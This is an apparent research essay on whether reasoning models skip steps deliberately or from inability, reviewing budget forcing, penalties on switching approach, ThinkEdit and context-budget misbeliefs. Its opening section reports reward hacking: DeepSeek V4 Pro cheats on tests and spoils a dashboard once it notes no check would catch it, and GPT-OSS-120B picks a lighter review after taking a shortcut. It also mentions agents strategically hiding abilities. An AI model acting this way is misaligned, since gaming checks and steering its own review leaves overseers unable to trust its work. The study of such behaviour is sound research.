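In the prime-number test, DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes planned an honest answer in its trace, then reversed with a sentence such as "I want to pass". The researchers took five of these sentences and regenerated the rest of the run about 100 times from each. They repeated this while rejecting the sentence and any close substitutes the model produced. The model cheated in 50% of the runs with the sentence and 45% of those without it, a difference of 5.1 percentage points (95% interval −1 to 11), so the sentence had at most a small effect.

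The reward may still have had an influence. When the researchers blocked the sentence, the model typically reread the submission script and noted, in different words, that a single failed test would reduce its reward to zero. Blocking the sentence therefore did not remove the reason it stated.

The dashboard task gives a clearer comparison. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro reached the speed target by spoiling the dashboard's appearance, after noting that no automatic check would catch this. The researchers repeatedly regenerated the run from just before that decision. When they blocked sentences about the missing check, cheating fell from 53 of 82 runs to 40 of 77, a difference that could be due to chance. A message saying the check was active again eliminated the cheating, while a similar message saying it was still disabled had little effect. The model's behaviour therefore depended on whether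 the check was active, though no single sentence about it was decisive.

In the type-error experiment, what the model wrote also did not match what it did. Its output mentioned grading in 19 of the 100 all-or-nothing runs but only 7 of the partial-credit runs, even though partial credit was what changed its behaviour.

Deliberate effort-saving is more usefully defined by what the agent would do under other conditions. An agent saves effort deliberately if it skips a step it could do because the step isn't worth the effort at the present reward, and it would take the step if the reward rose enough or the effort fell enough. The agent need not state this or be aware of it. A rat that avoids the barrier when there is other food, but climbs it when there is none, meets this definition. A model without a reasoning trace could meet it too. A model that writes "I'll stop here" to keep an answer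 short might not, if it would have stopped at the same point whatever the reward.

A stricter definition would also require the agent to keep track of having cut corners. In one test relevant to this, researchers let GPT-OSS-120B choose how a grader would review its work. The model almost always chose the review that would not run its script after runs where it had used a shortcut to get past the type errors, but always chose the fuller review after a run where it had properly repaired them. Its choice depended on what it had done, which a fixed preference for lighter reviews would not explain.

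Qwen-3-Coder-30B's response to partial credit is some evidence of deliberate effort-saving in the broader sense, provided that the new grading rule didn't just clarify the task. But this applies only to the repairs the model could make. Even with partial credit, no run repaired all 258 errors, and a response to reward can't show that the model could have done so.

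## Whether the agent can do the step it skipped

An agent that responds to partial credit can do at least some of the work, but it may be unable to do the rest. Making the agent take the step it skipped, or removing whatever led it to stop, tests this directly. If the agent then succeeds, it had the ability, unless the test supplied what was missing. Failure is harder to interpret, because the test may have hindered the agent.

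### Forcing a model to keep reasoning

An experimenter could distinguish the two imaginary agents described earlier by making them continue. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simple way to do this, called budget forcing. When the model is about to produce the marker that ends its trace, the software blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait", and the model continues. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and tried to stop. After "Wait", it reread the question and found three.

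Muennighoff and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the model solved 50.0% without forcing and 56.7% with it. Chance could easily explain this difference of two problems. The same paper gives a 95% interval from −13 to +20 percentage points for a one-problem difference between two versions of the model.

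Accuracy had levelled off by the sixth time the software blocked the marker, and blocking it too often sent the model into repetitive loops. The model still did not solve most of the problems it had failed. On this test, it looks more like the imaginary agent near the limit of its ability than the one that stops far short of it.

However, a model that writes more doesn't necessarily do more. In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Wu (2025) appended "Wait" to the answers of four other models on the same competition and sent the whole conversation back to them. The table gives averages over repeated runs.

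| Model | Accuracy at first | After one "Wait" | After two | Answers unchanged by the first "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces, almost never changed its answer. After the second "Wait", it repeated its previous response word for word 55.6% of the time. A model that repeats itself has not attempted the missing step, so its failure is not evidence that it can't do the step.

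Wu also found that the s1 model switched back and forth between answers. It solved one problem after a single "Wait", but after a second "Wait" it got that problem wrong and solved a different one. An experimenter who chose the best number of continuations after seeing the scores would therefore overstate the model's ability.

Later work has extended budget forcing. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes s1.1, a successor model that was trained on R1's traces and combines budget forcing with methods such as majority voting. *UniT* (2026) applies budget forcing to image generation. If the model stops before a set number of rounds, the software adds "Let's edit the image" and makes the model produce another image.

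*UniT* was designed to improve images, but its version of forcing is better suited to testing a skipped step, because the model has to carry out a particular action and can't just write more text. For an agent that has opened 11 of 80 files, the equivalent would be to reject its report until it has opened the other 69, then check whether it reviewed them properly.

### Penalising changes of approach

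A model can also write a long trace and still skip steps, if it drops each idea before working it out. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. The reasoning models they studied used 225% more tokens on average in wrong answers than in right ones, and changed approach far more often. The models may have given up on ideas too soon, but they were not saving tokens overall.

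The researchers asked two other models whether each abandoned idea could lead to the correct answer. More than 70% of wrong answers contained at least one idea that passed. The check made many errors, though, which weakens this as evidence of unused ability. When the researchers tried it on the final ideas of 55 wrong answers, it passed 18% of them. At that rate, a wrong answer with six independent bad ideas would have about a 70% chance of containing at least one that passed. The judging models also saw the correct answer, so they may have been able to finish ideas that the original model could not.

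A better test in the same paper changes how the model works on the problem. Before choosing each token, the model scores every candidate. Without retraining the models, the researchers lowered the scores of tokens that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively", for the first 600 tokens of each idea. This cut the odds of such a token by a factor of about 20. They ran each problem 32 times.

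| Model | Test | Accuracy, without and with penalty | Solved at least once in 16 attempts, without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | MATH500, hardest level | 83.1%, 83.7% | 95.8%, 96.4% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | GPQA Diamond | 57.6%, 59.1% | 90.3%, 91.2% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 38.3%, 44.1% | 62.7%, 74.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 61.4%, 64.1% | 81.7%, 83.0% |
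| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 73.8%, 74.8% | 89.8%, 89.8% |

QwQ's results on AIME suggest that it had been abandoning some ideas it could have completed. With the penalty, it solved problems it had rarely or never solved in 16 ordinary attempts. R1 gained little, although the penalty cut its switching words from 13.8 to 5.7 per answer, so R1's frequent changes of approach were probably more a symptom of being stuck than a cause of failure.

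*SmartSwitch* (2025) likewise finds that models switch between ideas prematurely more often on harder problems and in wrong answers. That correlation alone can't distinguish effort-saving from inability, because a model with no good ideas will also try many.

Wang and colleagues also asked R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway. It switched almost as often as before, and its accuracy fell slightly, to 72.4%. But they also told it in the same prompt to keep its responses brief, so this was a poor test of whether encouragement works.

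### Editing the model

In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) altered the model itself rather than adding words to its trace. They used three small models that had learned to reason from R1. From each model's answers to school mathematics problems, they collected traces of more than 1,000 tokens and traces of fewer than 100, and averaged the model's internal activity over each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction associated with longer reasoning. Adding a small amount of this direction while the model worked lengthened its traces, and subtracting it shortened them.

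They then looked for the attention heads that contributed most to short traces. (Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one.) In the top 2% of heads, they removed the part of the output that lay along the direction associated with short traces. The edit changed about 0.1% of the model's parameters, without further training.

On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, the edit raised the eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.3% to 89.0%. On the hardest MATH problems, accuracy rose only from 85.5% to 85.9%. Such a small edit is unlikely to have taught the model any mathematics, so it could probably already solve many of the school problems it had been getting wrong.

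It is less clear that short reasoning was the obstacle. Before the edit, the shortest fifth of this model's GSM8K answers were right 85.8% of the time, above its average. The edit raised that figure to 94.0%, but this improvement accounts for only about a quarter of the overall gain. The rest came from longer answers. The average trace across all benchmarks grew by only 3.6%.

The edit also seems to have affected how well the models follow instructions. The smallest model's score on elementary mathematics questions rose from 68.5% to 86.2%. Sun and colleagues found that the unedited model had sometimes ignored the multiple-choice options and written its own answer.

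Even if the edit works by lengthening short traces, we still don't know why they were short. The same heads could produce a fixed habit of stopping or compare effort with reward. An experimenter could distinguish these by varying the reward for both the original and the edited model. If the original model's effort rose with the reward and the edited model's did not, the heads would be doing more than producing a fixed habit.

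### Supplying the plan

Shojaee and colleagues gave models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, but the models may still have avoided writing out hundreds of moves. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that makes such avoidance unlikely. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number to each five-letter word in a set. In each turn, the researchers name one word, and the model adds its number to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning.

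In the main experiment, the models had to give the new total without reasoning first. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model that got each turn right 99% of the time would take about 69 turns to make a mistake in half of its runs.

Effort-saving is an unlikely explanation, because every turn requires one addition and one short reply, however long the task has lasted. The result is therefore good evidence of a limit on the models' ability to carry out the steps. Sinha and colleagues report the same trends when models could reason before replying, although a model could then save effort by reasoning less.

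Earlier mistakes also made later ones more likely. The researchers replaced the record of earlier turns with one in which a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This happened even in models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not show this effect. The earlier Tower of Hanoi calculation, which assumes a constant error rate, may therefore be too simple for models that answer without reasoning.

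In another experiment, the researchers named many words at once and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up at most six words. With reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 handled over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. This experiment isolates ability less well, because a long list requires a long trace, which a model might cut short.

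If Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432 numbers in one go, a newer Claude model that opened only 11 of 80 files is less likely to have stopped because it couldn't keep track of a long list. But reviewing a file is much harder than looking up a number, and Sinha and colleagues warn that success on their task doesn't guarantee success on long real-world jobs.

### A mistaken belief about the budget

An agent may stop early because it wrongly estimates that it is about to run out of context. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes this problem in Devin, the company's programming agent. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. When its estimate put it near the end of its context window, it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, even if it had plenty of room.

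Telling the model not to wrap up early worked only when the engineers put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. They also found, unexpectedly, that the model behaved normally when they enabled a context window of a million tokens but capped its use at 200,000. This was apparently because the model estimated that it had far more room than it would use.

This is a good test of ability because the model worked normally without using a longer context. It could do at least some of what it had been skipping, unless the version with the larger window differed in some other way. The result also shows that an agent can skip useful steps even when they don't take much effort. It might expect to run out of room, in which case wrapping up is sensible, or training might have left it with a habit of wrapping up whenever it seems to be near a limit.

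Cognition gives no figures for how often the model stopped early or how much the larger window helped, and the report covers a single model from September 2025. A controlled experiment would vary what the model is told about its remaining budget, keep the real budget fixed, and count the steps it completes.

### Steps that a model can do without writing them

A model may still have done a step missing from its trace, since it does some computation each time it produces a token. Researchers therefore need to know which steps a model can do without writing them out. Theoretical lower bounds on reasoning length partly answer this.

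*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified mathematical model of a language model. No matter how its input is split in two, the simplified model can carry only a fixed amount of information from the first part to the second each time it produces a token. One of its tasks is to decide whether a string of n zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that the number of reasoning tokens the model needs to get every string right grows at least in proportion to n.

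The proof shows that there are two strings the model can't tell apart. For each token, the model can use only a short summary of the first part of the string and a few digits from it. If the string is long enough, there are more possible first parts than summaries, so two first parts with different numbers of ones must share a summary. Other positions are filled with identical digits that draw the model's attention, so the digits the model looks up are the same in both strings.

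If the trace is short, two strings can look identical to the model at every step, so it writes the same trace and gives the same answer for both. But we can choose an ending that gives only one of them a majority of ones, so one of the answers must be wrong. A longer trace avoids the problem because the model can use it to keep a running count.

Tomlinson and colleagues prove similar bounds for two other tasks, one of which is to decide whether a path connects two points in a network. They then tested GPT-5.2 on all three tasks, with sizes from 5 to 101. With reasoning switched off, accuracy soon fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to input size. Models could find the largest number in a list almost perfectly without any reasoning, so a very short trace is suspicious on the counting task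 but not on the largest-number task.

The bounds describe how the number of tokens required grows with input size, for the hardest inputs of each size, so they can't give a minimum for any particular problem. For example, a string of 100 ones and a single zero may need no counting. The bounds are also about the simplified model, and real language models may differ from it.

The counting experiments also include a clear example of a skipped step. With its internal reasoning off, GPT-5.2 often refused to count the ones step by step, even when the prompt told it to, or went straight to a wrong total. With reasoning on, it was almost always right. Tomlinson and colleagues could not read its internal trace, but they think it was probably counting there. If so, it was able to do the step, though the experiment doesn't show why it refused to do it in its visible answer.

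Truncation tests can also show whether a missing step mattered. The experimenter cuts the trace at various points and asks for an answer each time. If the model already gives the right answer a third of the way through, it didn't need the rest of the trace to find it.

Longer traces can be shortened more without making the answer wrong. Wu found that the s1 model could still answer correctly with only a third of its original output, while models that normally write short answers began to get problems wrong when the limit was about 100 tokens below what they had originally used.

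The experimenter has to cut traces short instead of selecting short ones, because the two methods can give opposite results. Muennighoff and colleagues tried both with the same model on AIME. Accuracy fell when they cut traces short, but when they kept sampling until the model wrote a short trace, accuracy was higher for shorter traces. They suggest that naturally short traces tend to come from attempts that were on the right track from the start.

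A model that skips a step can also guess the right answer, especially when there are only two options. Suppose it judges a long string of zeros and ones without writing out a count. If it is right about half the time on closely balanced strings, it has probably skipped the count. If it is reliably right, it must have found the answer in some other way, so the lack of a written count doesn't show that it skipped the work.

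### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Forced continuation is a reliable test only if more reasoning helps a model that has the ability, and sometimes more reasoning may make its answers worse. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested nine models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. The hardest of their three benchmarks, HiToM, includes questions about what one character thinks another thinks, up to four levels deep. OpenAI's o3 got 83.8% right on HiToM at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. On the other two benchmarks, effort made little difference.

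Limiting reasoning helped some models. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy on HiToM rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. An experimenter who only made this model reason for longer would have underestimated its ability.

Switching reasoning off completely can hide ability too. On the deepest HiToM questions, Qwen3-32B solved 58 both with and without reasoning, 49 only with it and 39 only without it. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice, but neither mode alone seems to show everything the model can do.

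The harm may be smaller than these figures suggest. Gong and colleagues capped outputs at 2,048 tokens for models that allowed it. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM were mostly 8,000 to 10,000 characters long, or roughly 2,000 to 2,500 tokens of English, so the cap may have cut some models off before they could answer. If so, part of the drop at high effort came from missing answers, not worse reasoning. That would also explain why stopping Qwen3-8B at 1,500 tokens helped so much.

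*ThinkEdit* provides some evidence that doesn't depend on this cap. Steering its models towards longer reasoning on GSM8K improved the accuracy of the two larger ones but lowered that of the smallest by about 10%. Whether longer reasoning helps seems to depend on the model as well as the task.

### Hints and failed attempts

A test can also make a model look more able than it was. The word "Wait" suggests that something is wrong, so adding it only after wrong answers tells the model which answers are wrong. Muennighoff and colleagues avoided this by adding it whether or not the model was right. When they blocked the end marker twice and added nothing, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 93.0% to 90.2%, whereas with "Wait" it stayed at 93.0%. The effect of forcing therefore depends on the word added, not just on the extra tokens.

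A fair test should also count the correct answers the model abandons. In one of Wu's runs, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct changed a correct answer to a wrong one after the first "Wait". After the second, it restored that answer and corrected two others. Forcing also gives the model another try at the problem, so an experimenter should compare it with a fresh attempt that uses the same number of extra tokens.

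A supplied plan is a much bigger hint than a single word. If a model succeeds with a plan, it can carry out the steps, but it may not have been able to work out which steps were needed.

When forcing fails, the model may still be able to do the step. Its first answer is already in the trace, and if that answer is wrong, it could make further errors more likely, as the wrong totals did in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. Sun and colleagues add that "Wait" may not fit the model's natural line of reasoning. An agent that strategically hid its abilities could also produce any of the results described here.

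Failure is stronger evidence of inability when the experimenter knows that the method for getting the model to do the step works on that model. For example, a model made to continue might check short files correctly but miss errors in long ones, even after reading every line. If it also missed them in a fresh attempt where it was given a plan and plenty of room to work, a capability limit would be the most likely explanation.
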